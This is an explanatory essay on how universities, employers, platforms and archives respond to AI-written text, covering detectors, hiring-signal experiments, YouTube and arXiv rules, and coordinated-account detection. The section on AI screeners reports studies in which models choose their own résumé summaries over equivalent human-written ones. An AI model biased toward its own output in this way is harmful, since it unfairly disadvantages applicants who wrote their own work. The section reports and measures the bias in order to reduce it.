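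The University of Melbourne has kept Turnitin's detector. The university's *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool* argues that critics often rely on evidence about poor free tools and wrongly assume that a high score leads automatically to an allegation. This is a fair reply to some of the criticism, but the software doesn't show students their score or the highlighted passages, so an accused student depends on the university to share them.

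### Interviews and process records

A teacher can ask a student to explain her work instead of arguing about a detection score. In a case at Maastricht University, the examiners reported that a student couldn't answer questions about her own text or explain its main concepts, and that she wrote far better than she spoke. Her inability to explain the text is useful evidence, because somebody who has written an essay should usually understand it. The gap between her writing and her speech is weaker evidence, since many people write much better than they speak, particularly in a second language and with time to revise.

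An honest student might go blank when a panel questions her, but autistic students and those with anxiety or speech difficulties may be at a particular disadvantage. A university could give these students the questions in advance or let them answer in writing. It could also judge all students on what they say about the work, not on how confident they seem.

The main drawback of interviewing students is the time it takes. Interviewing 200 students for 15 minutes each would take a teacher 50 hours. Interviewing only the ten whose essays raise concerns would take two and a half hours, but those ten would know they were under suspicion. Interviewing another ten chosen at random would reduce the stigma and give the teacher some idea of how honest students perform.

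Records of how students did their work can protect honest students as well as expose cheats. The Groningen student's old bibliography supported his explanation, while the editing history in Hingham supported the school's case. Students need to know in advance which records to keep, which authors at NeurIPS did not know. The Hingham handout told pupils to save their whole exchange with any AI tool and explain why they had used it. That is a lot of paperwork for a pupil who asked a chatbot to fix one sentence, and it could discourage honest pupils from declaring small uses.

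An internet search history can also reveal more about a student's life than an essay's version history, which mostly concerns the essay. It may include searches about her health, religion or job applications, yet it proves little, because she could have used a chatbot on another device. ACU's students could in theory refuse to hand over their search histories, but one told ABC that when the alternative was repeating a unit, "you just do what they want".

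Companies now sell software that records the whole writing process. One example, Turnitin's Clarity, also checks for pasted and AI-generated text and offers an assistant that helps students but does not write for them. These records could spare an honest student from having to reconstruct her work months later. However, universities would be monitoring every student to investigate a few. A student who drafts on paper or dictates her essay because of a disability may also produce a record that looks suspicious, so universities using such software would need to accept other records from these students.

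### Supervised exams and open assignments

The University of Sydney has tried to make most AI detection unnecessary. Its "two-lane" system allows AI in some assessments. Danny Liu, one of the academics who designed it, told Bergin that the university wants to check whether students are learning instead of whether they are cheating. The University of New England (UNE), also in Australia, switched off its AI detector in February 2026 for a similar reason. UNE doesn't restrict AI in what it calls learning tasks, and tests students separately in controlled settings.

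This makes the rules much easier to follow. In an open assignment, a student can't commit misconduct merely by using AI, so a flag would prove nothing against her. In a supervised exam, staff can watch what she does. Some students will still cheat, as the Delhi case shows, but a university that catches a student using a chatbot during an exam doesn't have to infer AI use from her writing.

Supervised exams show little about whether a student can carry out a long research project or revise an argument over several weeks. A university can add supervised stages to this kind of work, such as a discussion of the draft, but this takes up teaching time. On open assignments, a good mark may reflect the AI's ability more than the student's. Relying more on supervised exams to correct for this gives an advantage to students who perform well in exams.

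A return to handwritten exams would be hard on some students with dyslexia, chronic pain or poor motor control. Many could take part fairly with extra time, rest breaks or a computer without internet access, but universities would have to arrange this for more assessments than before. Open assignments can be easier for these students, since AI can help a dyslexic student check her spelling or turn rough notes into clear sentences. If she has relied on that help all term, she will need to know well before the supervised exam whether she can use a spell checker.

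## Hiring: experiments, market data and employers' rules

Universities can test students in an exam hall, but employers usually have to start with a CV and cover letter that the applicant wrote at home. They read the letter partly for facts and partly for evidence of things they can't yet observe, such as the applicant's ability and how much she wants this job.

Economists call this kind of evidence a signal. In Michael Spence's 1973 theory, a signal is informative when it is easier for strong candidates to produce than for weak ones. Suppose a programmer who suits a job can write a tailored letter in 20 minutes, while one who doesn't needs two hours. If each thinks the chance of getting the job is worth an hour's effort, only the suitable programmer will write the letter, so an employer can reasonably prefer whoever sends one. Once a chatbot can write it in a minute, both will send one,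 and the employer will learn much less from a good letter, even if everything in it is true.

### Cover letters written with ChatGPT

In spring 2024, 137 students at two Dutch universities, all close to graduating and looking for work, each wrote a cover letter to one of four multinational companies. Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, who report the experiment in *Labor Market Signals*, gave one group ChatGPT 3.5, then the best free version, with a ten-minute guide to using it, and blocked it for the other. Two recruiters from the company graded each letter without knowing that there were two groups.

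Access to ChatGPT raised the average grade by 0.22 standard deviations, about enough to move a letter from the 50th percentile to the 59th. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6 per cent of the time, so the evidence for this small improvement is fairly weak. The weakest letters gained the most, which made good and bad letters harder to tell apart.

The improvement was mainly in the opening and closing paragraphs, but recruiters' interest in interviewing an applicant depended most on the letter's clarity and the section about motivation. Nearly three-quarters of ChatGPT users asked it for help with the motivation section, with no detectable benefit. ChatGPT reduced language errors by 39 per cent but used longer words, and recruiters rated the letters about equally clear with or without it.

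Abbas Nejad and colleagues found no effect of ChatGPT use on the chance of an interview and call any effect negligible, but their sample is too small to support that conclusion. Recruiters rated 28 per cent of the letters written without ChatGPT as having a high chance of leading to an interview. By a rough calculation from the published margin of error, the true figure with ChatGPT could be anywhere from 14 to 48 per cent.

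### Recruiters who guess

For a second experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues hired 401 recruiters online and had each of them grade five letters from a set of 12, half of which were by students who used ChatGPT. One group knew nothing about the AI use. Another knew that some letters involved ChatGPT and had to guess which, and a third knew which ones did.

The guesses were right 49 per cent of the time, no better than chance, and confident recruiters were no more accurate than unsure ones. A recruiter who rejected every letter she suspected would therefore have turned away people who wrote their own letters about as often as people who used ChatGPT. Recruiters might do better with text that an applicant pasted in without reading, since these students had an hour to work on their letters. The admissions officers whom Isley and colleagues tested did somewhat better than chance.

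Many employers are more confident than this evidence warrants. *AI company Anthropic's ironic warning to job candidates* (Burleigh, 2025) cites a 2024 survey by the company CV Genius, in which about 74 per cent of hiring managers said they could spot AI in an application and over half said they would be significantly less likely to hire someone who had used it. If the managers answered both questions honestly, some applicants are losing jobs over letters they wrote themselves.

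Recruiters who knew which letters involved ChatGPT didn't grade them lower on average, a milder reaction than in most experiments on disclosure, where trust fell. Among the strongest third of letters, however, they clearly preferred the ones written without ChatGPT. Abbas Nejad and colleagues conclude that recruiters reward a good letter when they can be certain it is the applicant's own work.

That conclusion is doubtful, because recruiters who did not know about the AI use preferred the same letters just as strongly (by 0.48 standard deviations, against 0.44 for those who knew). The strongest third contained only two letters of each kind, and the two human-written ones may have been better.

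Recruiters who had to guess whether a letter was human-written were less inclined than the uninformed group to interview the writers of the two strong human letters, though the difference is only weakly significant. Recruiters who knew these letters were human showed no such reluctance. A good writer may therefore lose an interview because of vague suspicion, even if nobody accuses her. A reliable label would help her, but in practice a recruiter has only the applicant's word.

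### Two studies of one freelance marketplace

On Freelancer.com, employers post short jobs, such as building a website, and workers bid for them with a price and a short written application. Employers can receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, according to the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, so anything that helps sort them is valuable.

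On 19 April 2023, the site gave workers on its more expensive plans a tool that writes an application with one click. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) analysed 5.8 million bids from the months before and after. They scored each application from 0 to 1 by how much its wording overlapped with the job advertisement, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. Workers used the tool for 16.8 per cent of applications and submitted more than three-quarters of those within a minute of clicking the button. The tool was most helpful to workers who had previously sent generic applications.

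Before the launch, workers with better-tailored applications were more likely to get a callback, which on this site means a private chat with the employer. The launch weakened the link between tailoring and callbacks by 52 per cent. Employers who had hired on the site before reacted more strongly than newcomers, perhaps because they knew what applications used to look like.

The link also weakened for applications written without the tool, by 36 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for those written with it. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, so they seem to have discounted good tailoring in general. Workers who wrote their own applications very likely lost something, even though nobody had broken a rule. The 36 per cent isn't a clean measure of their loss, because some workers who didn't use the site's tool probably used ChatGPT instead.

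Employers relied more on reputation instead. The link between callbacks and a worker's score for past jobs became 22 per cent stronger, which puts people seeking a first job at a disadvantage to established workers. Yet Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or finished work.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, reach a gloomier conclusion from the same site's market for coding jobs. They had a language model judge how well each application fitted the job. Before chatbots spread, an application one standard deviation better on this measure improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to pay more for workers who sent better-tailored applications, because those workers were more likely to complete the job. After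 chatbots spread, better-tailored applications no longer predicted completion.

Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market in which able workers find it easier to write a good application. They fitted it to data from before chatbots and simulated what would happen if employers learned nothing from the writing.

| | Cui and colleagues | Galdin and Silbert |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Before and after the site's AI tool | Before chatbots, and a simulation with no written signal |
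| Loss of the signal | About half, for callbacks | All of it |
| Jobs filled | No visible change | 1.5% fewer |
| Average wages | No visible change | 5% lower |
| Ability of those hired | Not measured | Top fifth hired 19% less often, bottom fifth 14% more often |

The two results differ mainly because the studies examined different questions. Cui and colleagues observed a few months in which AI had weakened but not destroyed the signal, and their data start in January 2023, when ChatGPT was already available. Galdin and Silbert removed the signal completely and held everything else constant.

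A market can also fill the same number of jobs at the same wages with less able people, and Cui and colleagues had no measure of ability that could detect this. Employers may not be able to prevent it by relying on reputation. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything employers can see about a worker apart from the application, including reputation, accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in the ability that applications used to reveal. In their model, able workers also tend to charge more, so they lose work when employers have little besides price to compare.

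The estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how workers and employers behave, so it's better read as a warning about where the market could go than as a measurement of its current state. Both studies also concern short freelance jobs. A school-leaver applying for a first permanent job has no reviews to show an employer, so she may lose more from the decline of the cover letter than a freelancer.

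### When AI makes screening easier

AI help doesn't always hide ability. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, treat the quality of an application as a sum:

quality = effort + expertise + help from AI + chance

How easily an employer can tell applicants apart by their letters depends on who gets more help from AI. For example, an expert's letter might score 8 without AI and a novice's 4. If AI adds 1 point to the expert's letter and 4 to the novice's, the scores become 9 and 8, and an employer can hardly tell the two apart. If it adds 3 points to the expert's letter and 1 to the novice's, the scores become 11 and 5, and the choice is easier than before.

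Cowgill and colleagues tested which happens in practice by running experiments in 2023 with 343 writers and 801 evaluators. About half the writers applied for jobs in data science or consulting, and the others pitched ideas for new businesses. Each wrote about one field they had worked in and one they hadn't, first alone and then with ChatGPT available. Evaluators knew which pitches involved ChatGPT and estimated how likely each writer was to have experience in the field.

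Evaluators rated the pitches written with ChatGPT slightly higher, but on average they gave writers the same 45 per cent chance of being experts with or without ChatGPT. They were worse at telling which writers were experts when writers used it. Cowgill and colleagues put the increase in screening errors at 4 to 9 per cent. The higher figure comes from an analysis of logarithms, which gives more weight to proportional changes in small errors. The average squared error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, so the overall harm was modest.

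ChatGPT made screening more accurate for writers from non-English-speaking countries. It helped the experts among them more than the novices, possibly because experts know enough of their field's English vocabulary to direct and correct a chatbot. If so, employers who forbid AI may make it harder to recognise good candidates whose English is weak. However, the experiments used ChatGPT as it was in 2023, and novices may need less skill to get a convincing letter from a current model.

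### AI screeners and human-written résumés

Some employers use AI to read applications, which can put people who write their own at a disadvantage. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) started with 2,245 résumés written before chatbots became common. They had several AI models write a new summary for the top of each résumé, using the facts in the rest of it. They then had each model compare its own summary with the human-written one and choose the stronger.

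After adjusting for differences in writing quality, Xu and colleagues report a self-preference of 67 to 82 per cent for the major models. This is the gap between how often a model chose its own summary and how often it chose the human one. At 82 per cent, the model chose its own about 91 times in 100 and the human one 9 times, although both described the same person. The models favoured their own summaries less consistently when the alternative came from another model.

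Xu and colleagues also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. If 10 per cent of the human-written résumés made the shortlist, 12 to 16 per cent of those written with the employer's model would.

These figures come from a simulation and from models of the GPT-4o generation, which are now well out of date. In the main test the models compared only two summaries of the same candidate, whereas a real screener also compares people with different work histories, and those differences may matter far more than style. But the Dutch experiment had a similar result. When Abbas Nejad and colleagues had ChatGPT grade the students' cover letters, it gave higher marks to the ones it had helped to write, though it wasn't told which they were.

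An employer that bans AI in applications and then screens them with AI may therefore favour the people who broke the ban. Employers can reduce the problem by instructing the model to ignore who or what wrote the text, or by combining its result with those of smaller models that favour their own writing less. A summary from the Robert H. Smith School of Business, *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, Smith Study Finds* (2026), reports that such measures cut the bias by more than half. In the paper, the reduction ranges from 17 to 63 per cent depending on the model, so an employer would need to test its own system.

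### Different rules for different stages

In early 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, told applicants, "please do not use AI assistants during the application process". It wanted to learn why they were interested in the company and how well they communicated without help. By July it had changed its mind, Burleigh reports in *$61.5 billion tech giant Anthropic has made a major hiring U-turn* (2025). That article dates the ban to May, but Burleigh had quoted it in February.

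The company's current rules, in Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process*, depend on the stage.

| Stage | AI use |
|---|---|
| Résumé and application questions | Allowed for refining a first draft that the applicant wrote |
| Take-home test | Forbidden unless the company says otherwise |
| Preparing for an interview | Allowed |
| Live interview | Forbidden unless the company says otherwise |

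This is clearer than a general instruction to use AI responsibly, and it mostly restricts AI use where the company wants to see what a candidate can do alone. Other employers have similar rules. Burleigh reports that Goldman Sachs warned applicants to one of its student programmes not to use ChatGPT, or even Google, during the interview process.

Employers can enforce rules on AI use more easily at some stages than at others. They can't tell from a finished résumé whether the applicant wrote the first draft, but this matters little if the facts are true. In a live interview, they can at least ask follow-up questions. Take-home tests are the weak point because, as with essays, AI is banned but nobody supervises the work. An employer could ask candidates to explain or change their test answers in the interview.

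NHS Employers' *Guidance on the use of artificial intelligence in candidate applications* (2025) advises recruiters in the British health service not to automatically reject applicants who admit to using AI or seem to have used it. It also advises against using unproven detection software. If an applicant suspected of using AI otherwise looks suitable, it recommends talking to them to check that they have the knowledge the job requires.

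Other parts of the guidance are less careful. Its "strong indicators" of AI include stilted language, unusual vocabulary and too many semicolons, which are also common in people's own formal writing, especially if they learned English from books. Identical answers from several applicants are better evidence of copying, but the applicants might all have borrowed from the job description. Since recruiters in the Dutch experiment couldn't identify AI use at all, a list like this could make recruiters more confident without making them more accurate.

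NHS Employers also suggests that employers ask applicants to declare which AI tools they used and for what. Recruiters would then have to guess less, but honest applicants will be safe declaring their AI use only if recruiters follow the advice not to reject them for it. NHS Employers notes that people from disadvantaged groups are more likely to use AI in applications, so they would suffer most if recruiters ignored that advice.

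Employers can also ask for less unsupervised writing. NHS Employers suggests replacing the general supporting statement with specific questions about the role, then interviewing shortlisted applicants by telephone. Applicants can still use AI to answer these questions, but the employer no longer depends on a page of general prose to judge their motivation.

### False candidates

An applicant who has a chatbot improve her cover letter is still the person who would do the job, but some applicants lie about who that would be. In October, the Justice Department (2026) announced action against schemes that placed North Korean IT workers in remote jobs at more than 70 US companies to raise money for their government.

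The schemes rely on laptop farms, which are US homes where an accomplice keeps the computers that employers send out, so that a worker abroad appears to be logging in from there. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*, reports that investigators targeted more than 40 homes in Texas in September and seized 187 laptops and other devices. Prosecutors accuse two Americans of helping a group of North Koreans earn over $3 million. In an earlier case, the Justice Department counted at least 80 stolen identities and more than 100 deceived companies, and one of the organisers was sentenced to 108 months.

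A ban on AI in cover letters wouldn't have stopped these schemes, because the main lie was about who was doing the job and where. A detector's flag wouldn't help to find the people involved either, because so many honest applicants also use AI. Burleigh cites 2024 data from the consulting firm Neurosight in which 57 per cent of candidates had used ChatGPT in their applications.

Identity checks address the deception itself, but simple ones can fail. In a case described by The Record, three Americans let North Korean workers use their identities, and two of them took drug tests for the workers. Each application used the name of a real person who was willing to help pass the checks. To catch this, an employer has to confirm that the same person attends the interview, shows the documents and does the work.

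It's unclear how much such checks burden honest applicants. The criminal cases show how many companies the schemes deceived, but not what share of applicants are false, and there appear to be no official figures on how many honest people fail a check or give up because of one. The nearest evidence is about employers. In the experiments by Cowgill and colleagues, evaluators were willing to pay an average of $39.37 for further evidence, such as a background check, when writers could use ChatGPT, and $37.27 when they couldn't. That shows slightly more demand for verification, but the figures don't measure the applicant's time, loss of privacy or risk of a mistake.

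The number of honest applicants wrongly rejected depends heavily on when the employer checks. Suppose 10 of 10,000 applicants are fake, and a check catches nine of them but wrongly fails 1 per cent of honest people. Checking everyone would turn away about 100 honest applicants to stop nine fake ones. If the employer checks only the 100 people who reach the final round, about one honest person will fail, and the employer will have time to look into that case.

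Late checks also mean that fewer people have to send a passport to a company that won't hire them. An employer could go further and ask new hires to collect their laptops in person, which would make laptop farms harder to run. But this would burden people who applied for remote work because they are disabled or live far away, so the employer should offer them another way to prove who they are.

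## Limits on volume and coordination at platforms and archives

A large platform can't question everyone who uploads something. YouTube receives more than 20 million videos a day, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026). Platforms therefore rely partly on rules about conduct, such as how much people post, how similar their posts are and who controls the accounts. Most of these rules apply regardless of how people made the content, so they should spare honest AI users. But AI lets honest people produce more and can make their work more alike, so their conduct may start to resemble a spammer's.

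### Mass-produced web pages

Google's rule on scaled content abuse began as a rule about automation. In January 2024, Search Engine Journal reports, Google's policy still targeted content "generated programmatically" to manipulate search rankings. Google announced the new rule two months later in *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024). The current version applies regardless of how a site made its pages, so a site that mass-produces worthless pages breaks the rule whether it pays a hundred people to write them or uses a chatbot.

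Google sets no maximum number of pages for a site. A museum that uses AI to translate 5,000 of its own catalogue entries might publish as many pages as a spammer who translates other people's articles. The museum complies as long as the translations help its visitors, but Google has to judge from the pages whether they do.

Google enforces its spam policy mostly through automated systems, and human reviewers can add a penalty called a manual action. An offending site may rank lower or disappear from search results. For its separate rule on material that outsiders place on well-ranked sites, Google promises to notify the owner and consider an appeal, and within the European Economic Area to answer quickly with more detailed reasons. Its spam policy sets out no such process for scaled content abuse. An owner whose ranking drops automatically may notice only that fewer people visit, and won't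 know whether a spam rule or a better competitor caused it.

### YouTube's change of wording

YouTube penalizes mass-produced videos mainly by not paying for them. Channels in its Partner Program earn a share of advertising and subscription revenue, which they can lose if their videos are too alike.

In June 2026 YouTube's rule covered what it called inauthentic content, including videos "easily replicable at scale". YouTube told creators that their videos could earn money if the average viewer could clearly tell them apart. In July YouTube reworded the rule and renamed it "generic or repetitive content". The version in force in August drops that assurance and now also requires each video to offer "creative, educational, or other value".

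Tubefilter describes the revision as clearer guidance that gives YouTube no new reasons to cut off a channel's income. But reviewers now have a harder question to answer, because viewers who would mostly agree on whether two videos differ might well disagree on whether a video has value. A creator who makes 300 short films, each about a different beetle, could be confident of passing the June test. Under the August wording, her income depends more on whether the reviewer sees value in the films.

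The revision also names a category of "unsatisfying or off-putting" content, such as staged rescues of animals in danger. YouTube's head of trust and safety, Matt Halprin, said channels built on such videos can lose their income whether or not they used AI, according to The Desk's *YouTube clamps down on low-quality, artificial intelligence-generated videos* (2026).

A third category does depend on how creators make their videos. YouTube doesn't let channels earn money from AI personas that pose as human experts on sensitive topics such as health, law or finance. The rule targets a real deception, since viewers may trust a doctor who doesn't exist. However, YouTube lists no exception for accurate advice, or for a real doctor who presents her own advice through an AI avatar to stay off camera.

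YouTube's reviewers can't watch every video, so they may focus on a channel's main theme and on the videos that are newest, most viewed, or account for the most watch time. The penalty can still cover the whole channel, so a creator with one popular, formulaic series could lose the income from more original videos that nobody at YouTube has watched.

### Appeals and enforcement figures

A creator has seven days to appeal a suspension that YouTube announces in advance, according to YouTube's *Monetization is disabled for my channel*. If she loses, she can't appeal again, but she can reapply to the programme 90 days after the suspension. If she misses the deadline, she can still appeal within 21 days of the suspension.

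When a creator appeals after a suspension, YouTube promises a decision within 14 days and, if the creator wins, readmission within 30. If those periods run one after the other, an honest creator who appeals on the first day could go 44 days without this income. YouTube may also withhold past earnings that it links to a violation.

Platforms often publish how many accounts or videos they have removed, but these counts don't measure how many of the removals were correct. A rise could come from more abuse, better detection or a lower threshold for removal.

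Successful appeals don't give an error rate either. Suppose a platform suspends 1,000 channels, 300 creators appeal and 60 win. The platform has reversed 6 per cent of all its suspensions and 20 per cent of those that creators challenged. It wrongly suspended about 200 channels if the 700 creators who didn't appeal were innocent as often as the 300 who did, but about 60 if all 700 were guilty. Both figures would be too low if the platform also rejected some valid appeals.

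YouTube doesn't appear to publish an error rate for its rule on repetitive content. A blind second review of a random sample would help estimate one, as it would for university misconduct cases.

### How platforms infer coordination

To enforce Meta's rule against inauthentic behaviour, investigators have to show that seemingly independent accounts belong to one operation. They look for behaviour that unrelated accounts seldom have in common, such as logging in from the same device, posting the same unusual sentence or repeatedly sharing the same link within seconds of each other. They can then connect each matching pair of accounts and look for clusters.

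Repeated matches between accounts can be strong evidence of coordination, even though a single match means little. Suppose two unrelated accounts have a 1 in 100 chance of sharing the same link in the same minute on any given day. If each day is independent, the chance that they do so five days in a row is 1 in 10 billion. But two supporters of the same football club may both share its announcements the moment they appear, so for them the days aren't independent and the calculation is badly wrong.

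A platform can't calculate its error rate in advance, the way ICML could with its randomly chosen phrases, because unrelated people match in timing or wording for ordinary reasons the platform may not know about.

Genuine groups can also suffer when a fake account joins them. In July 2018 Facebook (now Meta) took down the event page for a counter-protest in Washington because one of the hosts, a page called Resisters, was fake. Five genuine pages were co-hosting, and real activists objected that they were planning the protest themselves. Facebook had good grounds for removing Resisters, but deleting the event also cut the activists off from people who wanted to attend. Facebook could have removed the fake host and left the event to the others.

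### Independent people who use the same chatbot

Widespread use of the same AI model may make independent people look coordinated. Suppose 200 residents each write to their council to oppose a bypass, which makes 19,900 possible pairs of letters. If none of them uses AI and any two letters have a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing a distinctive sentence, the council should expect about two matching pairs.

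Now suppose each resident asks the same chatbot for a letter. They give it similar instructions, so it gives many of them the same arguments in similar words. If this raises the chance of a match to 1 in 100, the council should expect about 199 matching pairs. If those matches were spread at random, they would link about four-fifths of the letters in a single cluster, directly or through other letters. An investigator might mistake this for a campaign run by one person, even though every letter came from a resident who meant it.

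These probabilities are invented, and nobody appears to have measured how often systems for detecting coordination make this mistake. There is some evidence that people with no obvious connection submit identical text. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement about AI use in 95 ICLR submissions, whose authors may have taken it from a chatbot or copied it from one another.

An investigator could reduce the risk by asking several popular chatbots for the same kind of letter and ignoring any wording they commonly produce. Other evidence, such as one person creating all the accounts on the same afternoon, doesn't depend on writing style. But AI agents may weaken some of that evidence too. If thousands of people use agents that run on one company's servers, their posts may seem to come from the same place.

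More simply, the council could telephone some of the residents. If it picks 20 letters at random and all 20 residents confirm that they sent them, it can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 14 per cent of the letters are fake. A platform with millions of accounts couldn't check them all this way, but it might be able to check the few clusters it is about to remove.

### Two papers a month at arXiv

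arXiv's monthly cap involves no such inference, because it only requires counting. Boboris explains that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers, and volunteer moderators restricted the few people who went far beyond it. AI has made that limit uncertain. arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The last of these generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or about 22 for every 100 submissions.

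arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the cap's first month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Submissions rose 4.4 per cent that month, compared with an average of nearly 3 per cent a month over the previous two years. October had one more day than September but no more weekdays.

The cap caused no visible fall in submissions, but they might have risen even faster without it, and a single month is too short to tell.

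A per-person cap can lower the total only if a sizable share of papers comes from people who exceed it. This table shows an invented month with 40,000 papers.

| Papers each person wants to submit | People | Papers without a cap | Papers with a cap of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 5 | 800 | 4,000 | 1,600 |
| Total | 33,800 | 40,000 | 37,600 |

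The cap more than halves submissions from the most prolific people but reduces the total by only 6 per cent. If submissions then kept growing at nearly 3 per cent a month, they would return to 40,000 in a little over two months. The reduction would be smaller if some of the 800 had their co-authors submit papers for them, as telescoper expects large collaborations to do.

AI can increase the total number of submissions without making anyone unusually prolific. If it helps 10,000 people who would otherwise have submitted nothing to write one paper each, no per-person cap above zero will stop them. A cap works best against one person who floods the archive, which is the behaviour moderators could already spot most easily.

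### Whom the arXiv cap burdens

Enforcing the cap doesn't require deciding whether an author cheated, so it can't produce a wrongful finding. An author who reaches the cap has to wait, which is milder treatment for honest people than the rejections at NeurIPS. Everyone also knows the limit in advance, which wasn't true when moderators decided case by case who was submitting too much.

arXiv's submission cap still restricts some people more than others. Ten researchers who write together can submit 20 papers a month, while a mathematician who works alone can submit two. A fraudster who controls 50 accounts could submit 100. The cap is therefore hardest on productive people who submit under one name, and it depends on arXiv knowing who its submitters are. Any limit on how many AI agents one person may run would have the same weakness.

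Avasthi points out that rejected submissions count towards the limit of two a month, and that nobody may have more than three submissions active at once. If moderators decline a paper that an author submitted in good faith, she loses half her allowance for the month. This gives people a reason to check their papers before submitting them, but it also punishes them when a moderator makes a mistake.

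Her broader objection is that the cap makes the pace of science depend on how much time volunteers have, when it should depend on how much science people are doing. She has a point about researchers whose AI tools let them finish sound work in days. But moderators' time is limited with or without a cap, so if arXiv accepted unlimited submissions, the same researchers might wait longer for moderators to look at their papers. arXiv could instead raise the allowance for people whose earlier papers caused no problems, although this would favour established scientists over new ones.

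Most authors who occasionally finish several papers at once will only have to delay some of them. For example, an author who finishes five in October can submit the last in December. But an author who finishes five every month will keep falling further behind, and will have to choose which papers to leave out or post them elsewhere.

arXiv deals with careless AI use through a separate rule. Authors who submit unchecked AI output risk a year's suspension, CERN Courier (2026) reports. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, set the threshold at "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as citations to papers that don't exist or a chatbot's leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. This rule can catch someone who submits one careless paper a year, whom the cap would never affect. It can't catch a person who submits 20 dull but accurate ones, so arXiv has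 a use for both.

### Counting every author at STOC

The programme committee for the 2027 edition of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limits each author to five submissions and publishes the list of submissions with the authors' names. Every paper needs a video in which one of its authors explains it. Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but the committee is concerned that AI has made it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it.

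A limit on submissions per author is harder to avoid than a limit per submitter, because it applies no matter which co-author uploads the paper. But it can hurt people who are far below the limit. If the limit is five and a professor has already reached it, a student whose only paper is co-authored with that professor must persuade the professor to drop another paper or not submit. Removing the professor's name would get around the limit, but it would be dishonest.

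Each paper needs its own video, so the burden grows with the number of papers. An author who understands her work may need an afternoon to record one. Somebody with five AI-written papers he hasn't read has much more to learn, though he could have a chatbot write the script. A live conversation, like those Nihar Shah held with journal authors, would be harder to bluff through because he would have to answer questions. Shy authors and those with speech difficulties may need another way to explain their papers.

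STOC's rules may help even if they don't reduce the number of submissions, because public names and videos could discourage authors from submitting work they can't defend.

### When reviewing costs more than submitting

Open-source projects, which let anyone propose changes to their software, have a similar problem. A stranger can have an AI write a bug report in a few minutes, but a volunteer may need hours to find out that the bug doesn't exist. Suppose a project receives 100 reports a month, each takes two hours to check, and five are correct. The volunteers spend 40 hours checking reports for every real bug they find. If AI doubles the number of reports without adding any correct ones, they spend 80 hours.

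In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, announced that the project would stop paying rewards for reports of security flaws. Poor reports, many of them AI-written, were taking up too much of the volunteers' time. Ending the payments removes a reason to send speculative reports, and no one has to decide who used AI. But honest researchers, including those who use AI to find real flaws, also lose the money.

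Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, took the opposite approach and banned contributions made with AI tools in April 2024, citing concerns about copyright, ethics and quality. The ban spares volunteers from arguing about how much AI use is too much. But reviewers usually see only the finished code, so a contributor who hides her AI use may well go undetected, while one who mentions that a chatbot corrected a code comment has admitted to breaking the rule.

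Projects could also limit how much of their volunteers' time a newcomer can use. For example, a project might let each new contributor have one proposal under review at a time, and raise the limit after it accepts a few. Volunteers would then lose a few hours at most to a careless contributor. Skilled newcomers would also have to start slowly, but only until they had shown their ability.

### Readers who suspect a book is AI-written

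In September 2023 Amazon limited self-publishers on Kindle to three new titles a day. An author at that limit could publish 1,095 books a year, far more than anyone could write without AI. So the cap can stop only mass publishing, and it will affect hardly any honest authors.

Many AI-written books remain on sale. According to research cited in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026), the number of books released each month tripled between 2022 and late 2025, and more than half of new titles in 2025 contained AI text. Amazon requires authors to declare AI-generated text but doesn't show those declarations to shoppers, so readers have to guess, and they sometimes publish their suspicions in reviews.

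Dibia collected 863 one- to three-star Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers in eight categories. A language model scored how strongly each review suggested that AI had written the book. A second model and a human checked samples of the scores and largely agreed with them. Thirty-eight reviews (4.4 per cent) raised the suspicion of AI authorship. The rate was 35.1 per cent for books about generative AI and below 6 per cent in every other category. However, the generative AI category had only 37 reviews, and all 13 accusations in it concerned three books.

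Some of the accusations are certainly false. One reviewer thought that most of a book published in 2018 was AI-generated, and another compared a 2019 book to text copied from ChatGPT, but both books are older than ChatGPT. Two of the 38 reviews did not mention AI authorship, which leaves 36 whose reasons Dibia could classify.

| Main reason the reviewer gave | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Writing style | 8 |
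| Shallow or generic content | 7 |
| No evidence | 7 |
| Poor writing | 4 |
| Visible AI output, such as odd images | 4 |
| An author who may not exist | 3 |
| Factual errors | 2 |
| Unlike the author's other work | 1 |

Only the seven reviews about visible AI output or a possibly invented author rely mainly on evidence of how the book was produced. Most of the others describe a bad book, and people have written many bad books without AI.

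Suspicion of AI use also depends on a book's subject. Among reviews that complained strongly of shallow content, 13.0 per cent also blamed AI when the book was about AI or machine learning, compared with 4.4 per cent for books on history, self-help and gardening. Part of this difference may reflect real AI use, since people who write about chatbots may use them more. But readers of a book about ChatGPT may also be quicker to blame AI for dull prose, and Dibia's data can't separate the two explanations.

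Some honest authors can't easily avoid a style that readers distrust. All six accusations in computer security concerned guides to professional exams. These guides have to follow the published list of exam topics, so a careful one will look formulaic no matter how its author wrote it.

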